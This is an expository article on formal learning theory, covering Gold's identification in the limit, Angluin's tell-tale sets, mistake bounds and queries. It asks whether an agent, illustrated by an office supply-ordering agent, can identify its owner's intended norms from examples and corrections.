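# Can intended norms be identified from finite feedback?

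## What does it mean to identify a norm from feedback?

Formal learning theory studies mathematically when a learner who receives evidence piece by piece is guaranteed to reach the right hypothesis. Logicians and computer scientists developed it in the 1960s, mostly to study language learning and scientific inquiry. The same mathematics applies to teaching a machine how to behave. People give the machine finitely many examples, corrections and comparisons, and hope it learns the rule they meant instead of another rule that fits the same feedback.

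Suppose a small firm lets a software agent reorder its supplies. In the first week the office manager approves three orders: paper for $40 on Monday, coffee for $25 on Tuesday and toner for $90 on Thursday. The agent could conclude that it may place any order under $100, that it may order only on weekdays, that it may order only things that get used up, or that it may order anything at all. All four rules fit the three approvals. On Saturday the agent considers ordering a $60 desk lamp. The price rule and the rule that allows everything permit it, while the weekday rule and the used-up-goods rule forbid it. If the manager approves the lamp, that eliminates the last two rules, but many others still fit, such as "any order under $100 until the end of the year, and none afterwards."

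### Norms and norm classes

A *norm* here is any division of all possible acts into permitted and forbidden. An act includes the situation in which someone performs it, so ordering a lamp on Saturday and ordering the same lamp on Monday are different acts. A norm in this sense does not include reasons or degrees of badness, and any exceptions are part of the division. This definition turns the problem into one about sets. If we number the acts 1, 2, 3 and so on, each norm corresponds to the set of numbers assigned to the acts it permits. Learning theorists study these sets under the name "languages."

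The learner also needs a *norm class*, the set of norms it treats as possible, which is assumed to include the intended norm. If the class includes every possible norm, feedback about one act gives no information about any other. With ten acts, each either permitted or forbidden, there are 2^10 = 1,024 possible norms. After people mark seven of the acts as permitted or forbidden, eight norms still fit. For each of the three remaining acts, four of the eight permit it and four forbid it. Marking two more acts leaves two norms, which disagree about the tenth.

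With infinitely many acts, no learner is guaranteed to identify the norm. An adversary can mark the acts in order, giving each one the opposite of the mark that the learner's current hypothesis predicts. Since every norm is possible, the resulting marks match some norm in the class, and the learner's hypothesis is wrong about that norm at every step.

So someone has to assume a class, and the results depend on which one. Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction" illustrates this. Call an emerald "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before a certain time, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every green emerald examined before that time supports "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* works through the case in which the only possibilities are "all green" and one grue hypothesis for each switching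 time. A learner who keeps guessing "all green" until a blue emerald turns up always ends with the right answer, while one who keeps guessing that the switch is about to come never reaches the right answer if all emeralds are green. With other sets of hypotheses, though, the same kind of analysis sometimes favors guessing "grue" after a run of green emeralds. Likewise, whether to take the ordering agent's end-of-year rule seriously depends on what else the class contains.

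### Gold's game

In 1967 E. Mark Gold published the model of learning that most later theory builds on. Gierasimczuk (2010), in *Knowing One's Limits*, describes it as a game between Nature and a Scientist, and the game applies directly to norms. Nature is the adversary and the Scientist is the learner, and both know the norm class. The adversary picks a norm from the class, keeps it secret, and chooses the order of the data. The data then arrive one item at a time, forever, and after each item the learner names a norm from the class. The adversary never comments on the guesses.

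The items depend on the kind of feedback. An *examples-only stream* (a "text" in the literature) eventually shows every permitted act and never shows a forbidden one. A *labelled stream* (an "informant") eventually shows every act, each marked permitted or forbidden. If the office manager's approvals reach the agent but the refusals don't, the agent is on an examples-only stream. In either kind of stream, the adversary may repeat items as often as it likes but may not leave any out forever. Shafer (2021), in the Berkeley course notes *Language Identification in the Limit*, explains this requirement as a fairness condition, since a learner who never sees a permitted act has no way to find out that it is permitted.

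As an invented example of the game, suppose the acts are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the class contains every norm that forbids exactly one act. The learner knows this and has to find the forbidden act from examples of permitted ones. Gierasimczuk and Shafer both give a simple method for this class, which is to always guess that the forbidden act is the lowest number that hasn't appeared yet. Here is a session in which the adversary has picked the norm that forbids act 4.

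| Step | Act shown | Learner's guess at the forbidden act | Candidates that still fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1, 3, 4, 5, … |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 3, 4, 5, 6, … |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | 3, 4, 6, 7, … |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 4, 6, 7, 8, … |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 4, 6, 7, 8, … |
| 6 | 7 | 4 | 4, 6, 8, 9, … |

The learner changes its guess twice and is right from step 4 on. The method always works because only finitely many acts have lower numbers than the forbidden act, and each of them must turn up at some point. Once they all have, the forbidden act is the lowest number missing, and it stays missing. But the right-hand column never shrinks to a single entry. At step 6, for example, the record would look the same if the adversary had picked the norm that forbids act 6.

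Adding a norm that permits everything gives the class in which *at most one act is forbidden*. The method from the table fails on the new norm because every number eventually turns up, so the lowest missing number keeps rising and the guesses never settle. A learner could start by guessing that everything is permitted, but it would need some point at which to give up that guess, and no example of a permitted act can contradict it. No method identifies the enlarged class from examples alone, a result Shafer sets as an exercise. The reason is related to the fact that the new norm permits every act the stricter norms permit.

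### Three standards of success

Gold distinguished three standards for a learner. The strictest is *fixed-time identification*, which requires the learner to have the right norm by a step named in advance, whatever the adversary does. Few classes allow this from examples alone. One that does contains two norms, "only odd-numbered acts are permitted" and "only even-numbered acts are permitted," and the learner can tell which is right from the first example.

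In *finite identification*, the learner may wait as long as it likes before answering, but it gives only one answer, which must be right. An example adapted from Gierasimczuk is a class of norms that each permit act 1 and exactly one other act. The learner stays silent until it sees an act other than 1 and then names the norm. Its answer is certain to be right, but no deadline set in advance can guarantee that it will have answered by then, because the adversary can show act 1 any number of times first.

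The weakest demand is *identification in the limit*. The learner may be wrong any finite number of times, as long as it eventually settles on the right norm for good. Write L for the learner and e1, e2, e3, … for a stream that belongs to the norm N. Then L identifies N on that stream if there is a step n such that

L(e1, …, em) = N for every m ≥ n.

L identifies the class if this holds for every norm in it and every stream that belongs to that norm. The step n may differ from stream to stream, and the definition doesn't require the learner to detect that n has passed.

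The last two standards can differ even for a class of three norms. In an example adapted from Gierasimczuk, orders come in whole hundreds of dollars and the spending cap is $100, $200 or $300. The agent sees only approved orders, and the true cap is $200. After approvals at $100 and $200, it still can't announce an answer, because a $300 approval might still come. But an agent that always guesses the highest amount approved so far will be right from the first $200 approval onward.

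The word "every" in the definition matters because it is trivial to identify a single norm. A learner that repeats "act 4 is forbidden" regardless of feedback identifies that norm from the first step, but fails on any other. So it makes little sense to ask whether a particular norm is identifiable. The question is whether a single method succeeds across the whole class, including on the norms that the teacher did not have in mind.

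### Putnam, Gold and trial and error

The idea of succeeding in the limit came from the theory of computation. An ordinary decision procedure answers yes or no and stops. In Putnam (1961), *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski's*, the philosopher Hilary Putnam considered a machine that may change its answer any finite number of times, even if nobody can tell whether it has finished. A yes-or-no question is a *trial-and-error predicate* if such a machine eventually settles on the right answer for every input. Whether a given computer program ever halts is one example. No ordinary algorithm can answer this for all programs, but a trial-and-error machine can print "no," run the program, and switch to "yes" if the program halts, so it changes its answer at most once. Putnam compared the method to "Humean induction," in which someone who always bets on the latest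 answer makes finitely many mistakes and ends up right, but is never sure of it.

The journal version, Putnam (1965), *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski*, shows that trial-and-error machines can answer exactly the questions that an ordinary computer could answer with a perfect oracle for the halting problem. Putnam also showed that the predicates with a fixed limit on the number of mind changes form a smaller class. The article printed just before it in the same issue, Gold's *Limiting recursion*, covers problems that an algorithm can solve by an endless sequence of guesses that are all correct and identical after some finite point. Gold had already begun applying the idea to languages in a 1964 memorandum that became the 1967 paper. The examples-only stream was partly meant to model children, who hear plenty of correct sentences and, as Shafer notes, rarely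 hear an incorrect one along with a sign that it is wrong.

### What the model idealizes

Gold's learner has unlimited data and usually unlimited computing time. Gold required the learner to be an algorithm but didn't limit how long it may run, and some later results drop even the requirement that it be an algorithm. If no method can identify a class under these generous conditions because the data leave two norms open, a faster computer or a more capable system won't identify it either. The same conditions make a positive result less useful than it sounds, because the learner may need ten examples or ten billion before it settles on a norm, and the theorem doesn't specify how many.

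The machine has to act while it is still learning. *What is ambitious value learning?*, an essay about learning from human behavior an explicit function for an AI system to maximize, makes much the same idealization, assuming unlimited data and computation. The first problem it lists as left out is that the system might use what it has learned to choose actions before the learning has converged. In the session above, the learner at step 3 believes that act 4 is permitted. If it acts on that belief, it does the one thing the norm forbids, even though it would have known better one step later.

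However, the adversary can choose the order of the data, so a positive result holds even with the most unhelpful teacher. A negative result may depend on that teacher, and a learner might do better with a cooperative one or with random sampling. Frequencies also carry no information in Gold's model. In Shafer's example, Bob eats in a cafeteria that serves pasta, soup and salad. If he has ordered pasta and soup a million times each and never the salad, a sensible colleague concludes that he doesn't want salad. For a learner in Gold's game, a million orders of each carry no more information than one. People have drawn large conclusions from negative results of this sort, including that children must be born with knowledge specific to language, since they get so little correction. Johnson (2004) observes that views differ even on what exactly Gold's theorem shows. It seems safest to read a negative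 result as a proof that some further ingredient is necessary, without assuming which one.

Finally, the model assumes that a norm exists, belongs to the class, stays fixed while the data come in, and agrees with every item of feedback. All of these assumptions are doubtful for a person's values. In the discussion under the essay on ambitious value learning, one reader objected that someone with different life experiences would become a different person with different values, so watching people in many simulated environments could not yield one complete and consistent answer. The author replied that the essay series would not address this. In Gold's terms, feedback from such a person may not form a stream for any single norm. If it doesn't, a proof that the class is identifiable does not establish what the learner will settle on, or whether it will settle at all.

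## Which norms can be learned from examples of permitted conduct alone?

A learner that sees only examples of permitted conduct can identify the intended norm if it knows that exactly one act is forbidden, but not if it knows only that at most one is. In the second case, an adversary can defeat any learning method, and its strategy helps explain which other norms cannot be learned from such examples.

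### The adversary's strategy

To defeat a learner on the larger class, the adversary withholds one act while showing the others in numerical order. Once the learner guesses that the withheld act is forbidden, the adversary shows it, picks another act that hasn't appeared yet, and starts over. *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Tewari, 2025) gives this argument for sets of whole numbers. The table applies it to an invented learner that guesses that nothing is forbidden until the same act has been the lowest-numbered act not yet shown for three steps in a row, and then guesses that this act is forbidden.

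| Step | Act shown | Act now withheld | Learner's guess at what is forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | Nothing |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Nothing |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | Act 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 5 | Nothing |
| 5 | 6 | 5 | Nothing |
| 6 | 7 | 5 | Act 5 |
| 7 | 5 | 8 | Nothing |
| 8 | 9 | 8 | Nothing |
| 9 | 10 | 8 | Act 8 |

This process continues forever, and every act eventually appears, including those the adversary withheld for a while. The result is therefore a stream of examples for the norm that permits everything. But the learner forbids something at every third step, so it never settles on that norm.

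Waiting longer before calling an act forbidden doesn't help the learner. If it waits three steps the first time, then thirty, then three hundred, the adversary withholds each act for longer. If at some point the learner would never call the withheld act forbidden, the adversary never shows it. The stream then belongs to the norm that forbids that act, and the learner fails to learn that norm.

The patient learner treats the long absence of an act as a sign that it is forbidden. The philosopher Jesse Prinz suggested that children might make up for the lack of correction in a similar way, by predicting what they will hear and treating failed predictions as evidence against their current rule. Johnson replies that a proof of this kind applies to every possible learner, including those that have biases, use clever strategies or draw conclusions from absence. An absence would be evidence if the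 examples were drawn at random from the permitted acts, but Gold's adversary chooses their order.

Charikar and colleagues study a learner that may name several norms at each step, only one of which has to be right. With two guesses, "at most one act is forbidden" becomes easy to identify. One guess is always that nothing is forbidden, and the other is that the only forbidden act is the lowest-numbered one not yet seen in the examples. These guesses still leave open whether that act is permitted. They prove that a learner with k guesses can identify a class exactly when the class splits into k parts that are each identifiable with a single guess. So combining two classes that are each identifiable with a single guess can produce one that isn't. In ordinary statistical classification, combining two learnable classes gives another learnable class.

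### Tell-tale sets

When a learner sees only examples of permitted conduct, no example will ever contradict a guess that permits everything the true norm permits and more. A guess that forbids an act the true norm permits can be corrected, because that act will eventually appear among the examples. So before settling on a norm, the learner needs some assurance that the true norm isn't narrower.

In 1980 the computer scientist Dana Angluin worked out exactly when a learner can have this assurance. A *tell-tale set* for a norm N is a finite set T of acts that N permits, such that no norm M in the class satisfies

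T ⊆ M ⊊ N.

A finite set T of examples permitted by a norm N is a tell-tale set for N if no strictly narrower candidate norm permits all of T. If the candidates are spending caps of $100, $200 and $300, a single $200 order is a tell-tale set for the $200 cap, because the only narrower norm, the $100 cap, forbids it.

Angluin's theorem covers *countable* classes, those whose norms can be put on a numbered list, possibly an endless one. In its modern form, stated in *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a countable class is identifiable from examples alone if and only if every norm in it has a tell-tale set. In the class of norms that forbid at most one act, the norm that permits everything has no tell-tale set. For any finite set of acts, a norm that forbids only one act outside the set still permits the whole set and is strictly narrower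 than the norm that permits everything.

*Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data* (Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles, 2007) outlines both halves of the proof. The half showing that tell-tale sets are enough uses a numbered list of norms. At each step, the learner guesses the first norm on the list that permits everything shown so far and whose tell-tale set has appeared in full. Once the true norm's tell-tale set has appeared, the true norm always qualifies, so the learner can only go wrong by guessing one of the finitely many norms earlier on the list. Suppose one of these, M, keeps qualifying forever. Then M permits every act that the true norm permits. The true norm also permits all of M's tell-tale set, since the whole set has appeared on the stream. By the definition of a tell-tale set, the true norm can't be strictly narrower than M, so the two are the same. Every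 wrong norm earlier on the list therefore fails to qualify from some point on, and the learner settles on the right one.

The other half starts with a learner that identifies the class and extracts the tell-tale sets from that learner. For each norm N, there must be a finite run of permitted acts after which no further acts permitted by N will change the learner's guess. Lenore and Manuel Blum had proved this in earlier work. If there were no such run, an adversary could always find a continuation that changes the guess, add the next permitted act so that none is left out, and repeat. This would produce a proper stream for N on which the learner never settles.

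Let T be the set of acts in that run. The learner must be guessing N by the end of the run, because the run could continue as a stream for N. Suppose some strictly narrower norm M in the class also permitted every act in T. The adversary could show the run and then the acts M permits, which would be a proper stream for M. But N permits all of those acts too, so the learner would stay with N and be wrong. Since the learner identifies the whole class, no such M exists, and T is a tell-tale set for N.

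*Query Feedback and Teaching for Stable and Certifiable Language Generation* (Mansouri, Pour and colleagues, 2026) describes an equivalent condition that may be easier to picture. The condition is that each norm can be assigned a finite set of acts it permits, such that no two norms each permit every act in the other's set. The learner can then wait until every act in some norm's set has appeared, and guess that norm if it permits every act seen so far. Two norms can never qualify at the same time, because each would have to permit the other's whole set.

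Gold's best-known negative result is that a class of norms isn't identifiable from examples alone if it contains every finite norm, meaning every norm that permits only finitely many acts, and at least one infinite norm N. For any finite set of acts that N permits, the norm permitting exactly those acts is also in the class and is strictly narrower than N. So N has no tell-tale set, which identification from examples requires.

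In the office, the finite norms are fixed lists of approved orders, and the infinite norm could be a policy such as "anything under $100, on any day." An agent that considers only lists will succeed by guessing that the list contains exactly the orders it has seen approved. If it considers every possible list and also the policy, no method guarantees that it will eventually identify the right norm. The same result rules out learning some standard families in computer science from positive examples alone, such as the class of all regular languages, which contains every finite language and many infinite ones.

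Johnson stresses that the difficulty comes from how the candidate norms relate to one another, not from how complicated or numerous they are. If no two norms in an infinite class share a permitted act, the first example identifies the norm. The class "at most one act is forbidden" cannot be learned from permitted examples alone, even though its norms are about as simple as norms get.

### Some familiar kinds of norm

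Some norms permit exactly one act in each situation, such as a norm that assigns one supplier to each product. If N and M are both norms of this kind and N permits everything M permits, then they permit the same act in every situation and are the same norm. No norm in the class is therefore strictly narrower than another, so any finite set of permitted acts serves as a tell-tale set, and a countable class of such norms is identifiable.

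If the agent knows that each product has only one permitted supplier, each example of permitted conduct rules out all the alternatives. When the agent sees the manager buy toner from Smith, it can infer that buying toner from Jones is forbidden, so it learns as much as it would from examples labelled permitted or forbidden. Suppose instead that Smith and Jones are usually both permitted, but that one of them may be forbidden for one product. An approved purchase from Smith then doesn't show whether buying from Jones is permitted. This is again the case where at most one act is forbidden.

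Suppose the spending cap can be any whole multiple of $100. A single order at the cap is a tell-tale set, and guessing the highest amount approved so far works, as it did with three caps. If the class also includes "there is no cap", no method works, because any finite set of approvals has a highest amount, and a cap at that amount permits all of them while being narrower than no cap.

Johnson proves Gold's theorem for classes made up of a growing chain of norms and one norm that permits whatever any of them permits. The adversary shows $100 orders until the learner guesses a $100 cap, then adds $200 orders until it guesses a $200 cap, and so on. If the learner keeps raising its guess to match, it never settles on a guess, even though the stream has no cap. If it ever stops doing so, the adversary adds no larger orders, and the learner is wrong about the cap.

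A minimum is much easier to learn than a cap. Suppose an order needs some unknown number of days' notice, possibly zero. Once the manager has approved an order with three days' notice, the minimum must be zero, one, two or three. The learner guesses three and lowers its guess whenever the manager approves an order with less notice, so the guess can change at most three more times. The possibility that there is no minimum doesn't prevent learning, because the guess can't go below zero.

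A class of norms has *finite thickness*, a property Angluin identified, if only finitely many norms in the class permit any given act. The class of minimums has this property, which guarantees that each norm N in the class has a tell-tale set. The set starts with any act that N permits. Only finitely many norms narrower than N also permit that act, and for each of them we add one act that N permits and the narrower norm forbids. The resulting set is finite, and no narrower norm permits all of it. Finite thickness isn't necessary for tell-tale sets, though. The class of caps lacks it because every cap permits a $100 order, and the class of norms that each forbid exactly one act lacks it too.

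Lange and colleagues discuss a class of patterns made of fixed steps and repeatable blocks. Treated as norms, these patterns are procedures, such as "get one or more quotes, then place the order." If every block has to run at least once, a procedure that fits a six-step record can't have more than six compulsory steps, so only finitely many procedures fit the record and the class is identifiable. But if people may skip blocks, the same record also fits procedures with any number of additional blocks that nobody used. Angluin showed that the class is then no longer identifiable once there are at least two kinds of step.

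Many rules require an act to meet several conditions at once. Suppose n conditions might matter and the norm requires some of them. The learner first assumes that the norm requires all n, then drops any condition that an observed permitted act doesn't meet.

For example, an agent may start by assuming that an order must cost less than $100, be placed on a weekday, be for something that gets used up, and come from the usual supplier. The manager cares only about the price and the supplier. When the manager approves coffee on a Saturday, the agent drops the weekday condition. When the manager approves a desk lamp on a Tuesday, the agent drops the used-up condition, and its guess is then right. It will never drop the other two conditions, because every permitted order meets them.

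Every mind change removes at least one condition, so there are at most n mind changes. No learner can guarantee fewer, because the adversary can begin with acts that meet every condition, wait until the learner guesses the strictest norm, and then relax the conditions one at a time. This class would be identifiable anyway, since every finite class has finite thickness, but the bound allows far fewer mind changes than checking the norms one by one could require. With 20 conditions, there are over a million possible norms and at most 20 mind changes.

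### Rules that can take one more exception

A general rule that permits infinitely many acts may have any finite list of exceptions, and each list defines a norm. No norm in this class has a tell-tale set. For any finite set of acts that a norm permits, the norm also permits some act outside the set. Adding that act to the exceptions gives a strictly narrower norm in the class that still permits the whole set. In the class "at most one act is forbidden," only the most permissive norm lacked a tell-tale set.

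Allowing a larger fixed number of guesses, k, doesn't make the class identifiable either. By the theorem of Charikar and colleagues, k guesses are enough only if the class can be split into k parts that are each identifiable with a single guess. Suppose there were such a split. The norm without exceptions is in one of the parts and has a tell-tale set there. Adding an exception outside that set gives a narrower norm that still permits the whole set, so it can't be in the same part. Adding a second exception, outside the tell-tale sets of both norms, gives a norm that can't be in either of their parts. After k exceptions, the resulting norm can't be in any of the k parts, so no such split exists.

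If the learner knows that the norm has exactly three exceptions, the class is identifiable, because no norm with exactly three exceptions is narrower than another. If it knows only that there are at most three, it needs four guesses.

Limiting the number of separate permissions can work much better. Lange and colleagues report that if a class has finite thickness, then for any fixed k, norms that combine up to k of its members are also identifiable. Suppose that each permission covers either one particular order or all orders, and that the manager has granted at most five. The agent can guess that only the orders approved so far are permitted. If a sixth different order gets approval, the agent knows that all orders are permitted. With no limit on the number of permissions, the class contains every finite norm and an infinite one, so Gold's theorem applies.

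Ordinary norms look a lot like rules that can have endless exceptions. "Supplies under $100 are fine" doesn't hold the week before the office moves, or if the supplier is suing the firm, or if a colleague ordered the same thing yesterday. The manager could think of more exceptions and would probably be surprised to be asked for a complete list. Approvals in normal weeks are consistent with a norm that has any of these exceptions or none of them.

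However, the class in the proof allows arbitrary exceptions, such as toner on one particular Thursday. People usually have reasons for their exceptions, and one reason covers many acts. If the possible reasons form a finite list that the learner knows, the learner can treat "this reason doesn't apply" as another condition the norm may require. It then needs at most one mind change per reason, so a rule with many exceptions is no harder to learn than a list of conditions.

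Sorting exceptions by reason doesn't help, however, if the list of reasons is open-ended. Suppose there are infinitely many possible reasons, each applying to its own separate set of acts, and the norm makes exceptions for finitely many of them. Any finite set of examples leaves some reasons untouched. Adding one of those as an exception gives a narrower norm that fits the examples just as well, so again there are no tell-tale sets. Learnability therefore depends on whether only finitely many considerations could ever justify an exception and whether the learner's class contains all of them. That may be true for office supplies, but it is harder to believe for norms that have to cover circumstances nobody has encountered yet.

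Even if human norms belong to an unlearnable class, the practical consequences may be modest. Johnson makes this point about language. Children grow up in normal surroundings, where no adversary chooses their sentences, and one estimate is that they acquire their language after about 4.3 million sentences. The language they end up with only has to be similar enough to the one around them. Johnson compares this to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which implies that no accurate calculator can compute every truth of arithmetic, although people who use calculators never run into the truths that are out of reach.

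This comparison is less reassuring for norms than for language, because exceptions to norms often concern rare circumstances, and ordinary approvals may include nothing relevant to them. An agent that misses one exception could also do something its owner would never have allowed, whereas a child who gets one unusual construction wrong has still learned English.

### When the learner must be an algorithm

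The theorem as stated allows the learner to be any function from data to guesses, even one that no computer could compute. Angluin's theorem has a stricter version for learners that must be algorithms, as Gold's had to be. It assumes that an algorithm can decide whether any given norm on the list permits any given act. An algorithm can then identify the class if and only if some algorithm can list the members of a tell-tale set for every norm.

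The listing algorithm doesn't have to indicate when a list is complete. The learner uses the part of each tell-tale set listed so far, so it sometimes guesses a norm too early and has to withdraw the guess when the algorithm lists another member that hasn't appeared among the examples. Since tell-tale sets are finite, this can happen only finitely often for each norm.

Some classes have tell-tale sets that no algorithm can list. Lange and colleagues explain that an algorithm can still reach a point on such a class after which all its guesses are right. From then on, its verdicts on particular acts no longer change, but it may keep switching forever between different descriptions of the same norm.

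A learner is *conservative* if it changes its guess only when an example contradicts it. A successful conservative learner never guesses a norm strictly wider than the true one, because no example would make it give up that guess. This seems a sensible safeguard for a machine that acts on its guesses, but some classes of norms can be identified only by algorithms that are not conservative.

Lange and colleagues describe such a class. In office terms, each computer program has its own account, and each norm permits orders on only one account. Every account has a norm with no cap. If the account's program halts after s steps, the account also has norms with caps of $1, $2 and so on up to $s. If the program never halts, the account has only the uncapped norm.

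An ordinary algorithm can identify this class. The first example reveals the account, and the learner guesses "no cap" while it runs the program. If the program halts after s steps, the learner switches to guessing that the cap is the highest amount it has seen. It returns to "no cap" if an order ever exceeds $s.

No conservative algorithm can succeed on this class. Suppose one is shown orders of $1, $2, $3 and so on for one account until it guesses a norm that permits all of them and also the next amount up. It must eventually make such a guess, because there may be no cap. Let $m be the highest amount shown by then. If the program halts after m steps or more, the class contains a norm with a cap of $m. The guess is strictly wider than that norm, so no order permitted under the cap would be a counterexample, and a conservative algorithm would never withdraw the guess. So if the algorithm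 identifies the class, the program must halt in fewer than m steps or not at all. Running it for m steps would show which, and doing this for every program would solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do. Any algorithm that succeeds on this class must therefore sometimes guess a norm that is too permissive and withdraw it without having seen a counterexample.

Computability also limits the learning of norms with one right act per situation. Papazov and Flammarion (2025), in *Learning Algorithms in the Limit*, recall Gold's proof that no single algorithm can learn every function that a program can compute for all inputs, even if it eventually sees the correct output for each input. Such a function can represent a norm, with situations as inputs and the right acts as outputs. A learner with no computational limits can identify any norm in this class, because the class is countable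 and no norm in it is narrower than another.

An adversary argument shows why no algorithm can identify every computable norm. Suppose each situation has two options, A and B. The adversary makes A right in successive situations until the learner's current guess predicts A for the next one, then makes B right there and begins again. It checks the guesses in parallel, in case one of them is a program that never produces an answer. The learner must eventually predict A in each round, because "A from here on" is one of the norms it has to identify, so it is wrong infinitely often. If the learner is an algorithm, the adversary can be one too, so the norm it produces is computable and belongs to the class the learner was supposed to identify.

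The result changes if the norm has to be quick to apply. Papazov and Flammarion prove that an algorithm can learn all functions computable in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. They also show that an algorithm can learn every computable function if each example comes with a rough upper limit on how many steps it took to work out the right answer. The algorithm can then reject a candidate program that takes too long instead of waiting indefinitely for an answer.

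## What do corrections add?

Many of the classes in the last section were unlearnable because no example of permitted conduct can show that a guess is too permissive. A correction can show this, because if the office manager refuses a toner order, the agent has to give up every rule that permitted the order.

People use the word "correction" for several kinds of feedback, though, and some of them are far more informative than others.

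| What the manager does | Example | Formal model |
|---|---|---|
| Gives a verdict on an act someone else chose | Marks a colleague's old orders as fine or not fine | Labelled stream |
| Gives a verdict on the agent's own act | Answers when the agent asks about a lamp, or cancels the lamp after the agent orders it | Membership query if the agent only asks, "apple tasting" if it has to act |
| Gives a counterexample to the agent's whole hypothesis | Reads the agent's rule and points out an order it gets wrong | Equivalence query |
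| Supplies a better act | Changes a $1,000 order to $300 | Correction query |

### A label for every act

A learner can identify any countable class of norms from a labelled stream. Li and colleagues credit this theorem to Gold's 1967 paper. In the method, called *identification by enumeration*, the learner lists the norms in the class as N1, N2, N3 and so on, and always guesses the first one that agrees with every label so far.

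Suppose the intended norm first appears on the list at place k. No label contradicts it. Each of the k − 1 norms before it classifies at least one act differently, and that act eventually appears in the stream with its label, which rules the earlier norm out. After finitely many steps, all k − 1 are ruled out, and the learner guesses Nk from then on. Because the learner only moves down the list, it changes its guess at most k − 1 times.

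With corrections, a learner can easily identify the class "at most one act is forbidden," which no learner can identify from examples alone. If the list starts with "nothing is forbidden," the learner guesses that until it sees a refusal, and then guesses that only the refused act is forbidden. Spending caps together with "there is no cap" also form a countable class, as do general rules with any finite list of exceptions, so a learner can identify those from a labelled stream too.

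The theorem doesn't cover the class of all possible norms, because that class is too large to list. It also assumes that the learner can work through a list of the norms in the class. No algorithm can list exactly those programs that always produce an answer, so the theorem doesn't conflict with the earlier result that no algorithm can identify every computable norm.

The method also depends on listing complete norms, including their exceptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes ornithologists who want to know only whether basically all ravens are black or basically all are white, allowing for finitely many exceptions either way. No finite record contradicts either hypothesis. An ornithologist who starts with "basically white" and waits for a contradiction can count every black raven as another exception, forever. One method that works is to switch hypotheses whenever more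 than 70% of the ravens observed so far have the other color. An agent that tries to learn only whether orders are "generally fine" would face the same difficulty.

### Counting mistakes

Gold's theorem doesn't limit how many mistakes the learner makes. With a million norms on the list, identification by enumeration could require 999,999 mind changes. *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound* (Littlestone, 1988) studies how to make few mistakes in the worst case. In its model, the learner sees one act at a time, predicts whether it is permitted, and then finds out the right answer. An adversary can choose the acts and their order.

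The *halving algorithm* predicts whatever the majority of the version space implies, where the version space is the set of norms that still fit all the feedback. Each wrong prediction rules out at least half of those norms, so a learner choosing among N norms makes at most log2 N mistakes. With a million norms, it makes at most 19, because 1,000,000 divided by 2^19 is about 1.9, which leaves only one norm after 19 mistakes.

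Suppose that 1,000 conditions might matter for an order and that exactly three of them do. An agent that drops conditions one by one, as in the last section, could make 997 mistakes, one for each irrelevant condition. There are 166,167,000 ways to choose three conditions out of 1,000, so the halving algorithm makes at most 27 mistakes. Keeping a list of 166 million norms is impractical, and for richer classes keeping such a list is impossible. Littlestone's main contribution was a fast algorithm for such rules that doesn't need the list. Its number of mistakes also grows only logarithmically with the number of irrelevant conditions.

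The halving bound is sometimes much too high. If exactly one of a million acts is forbidden, there are a million possible norms, but a learner that predicts "permitted" until corrected will be wrong at most once. Littlestone used trees to find the lowest limit on mistakes that any learner can guarantee. Each branching point in a tree is an act, with one branch for "permitted" and one for "forbidden," and each path through the tree must fit at least one norm in the class. The lowest limit is the largest k for which the class has a complete tree with k levels of acts. This number was later named the *Littlestone dimension* of the class.

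An adversary with such a tree can force k mistakes. It asks about the act at the top, declares the learner's prediction wrong, follows the branch for the corrected answer and asks about the next act. Some norm fits all of these corrections, because the tree has a norm for every path.

The learner can also keep its mistakes to at most k. Before each prediction, it splits the version space into the norms that permit the act and the norms that forbid it, and predicts the answer whose part has the larger dimension. The two parts can't both have the same dimension as the whole version space, since joining their trees under the new act would make a tree with one level more than that dimension allows. So each mistake lowers the dimension of the remaining norms, which can happen at most k times.

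With eight possible spending caps, from $100 to $800, the dimension is three. The adversary can ask about a $500 order, which four of the caps permit, then split the remaining four in half, and then the remaining two. If every multiple of $100 is a possible cap, trees of any height exist, and there is no advance limit on the learner's mistakes. The learner still identifies every cap in the limit, so identifiability in Gold's sense doesn't guarantee a mistake bound.

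A mistake bound doesn't indicate when the mistakes will happen, either. As Littlestone points out, the same act might come up any number of times before the learner meets one it can't yet judge. An agent that has made no mistakes for a year may still make all 19.

### Asking about acts and asking about rules

So far the learner has not been able to choose which acts come up. In *Queries and Concept Learning*, Angluin (1988) considered learners that ask questions. In a *membership query*, the learner asks whether a particular act is permitted. In an *equivalence query*, it submits a whole hypothesis, and the teacher either answers "yes" or gives a counterexample, an act that the hypothesis gets wrong. The learner must succeed whichever counterexample the teacher picks.

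Suppose again that exactly one of a million acts is forbidden. A learner using membership queries may hear "permitted" 999,999 times before it knows which act is forbidden. Equivalence queries are no better if every hypothesis must also forbid exactly one act. When the learner guesses that act 17 is the forbidden one, the teacher can truthfully answer that act 17 is permitted, which eliminates only one candidate.

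If the learner may submit hypotheses from outside the class, one query is enough. It submits "nothing is forbidden," which it already knows to be false, and the only possible counterexample is the forbidden act. Angluin also describes a *subset query*, which asks whether everything the hypothesis permits is really permitted. This query lets the learner stay inside the class. If it wrongly guesses that act 17 is forbidden, the only possible counterexample is again the forbidden act.

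How much a manager's correction helps therefore depends on what the agent asks and which of its errors the manager points out, even if the manager's knowledge of the norm stays the same. "No, lamps are fine" and "no, you can't buy toner on credit" may both be correct replies to the same wrong rule, but one might be almost useless to the agent while the other settles the matter.

Submitting a hypothesis from outside the class also helps in general. For any finite class, the learner can submit the rule that permits an act whenever more than half of the remaining norms permit it. Any counterexample then eliminates at least half of those norms, so a million norms need at most 19 equivalence queries. Littlestone showed that equivalence queries are closely related to mistakes, since a learner can predict with a hypothesis and treat its first wrong prediction as a counterexample.

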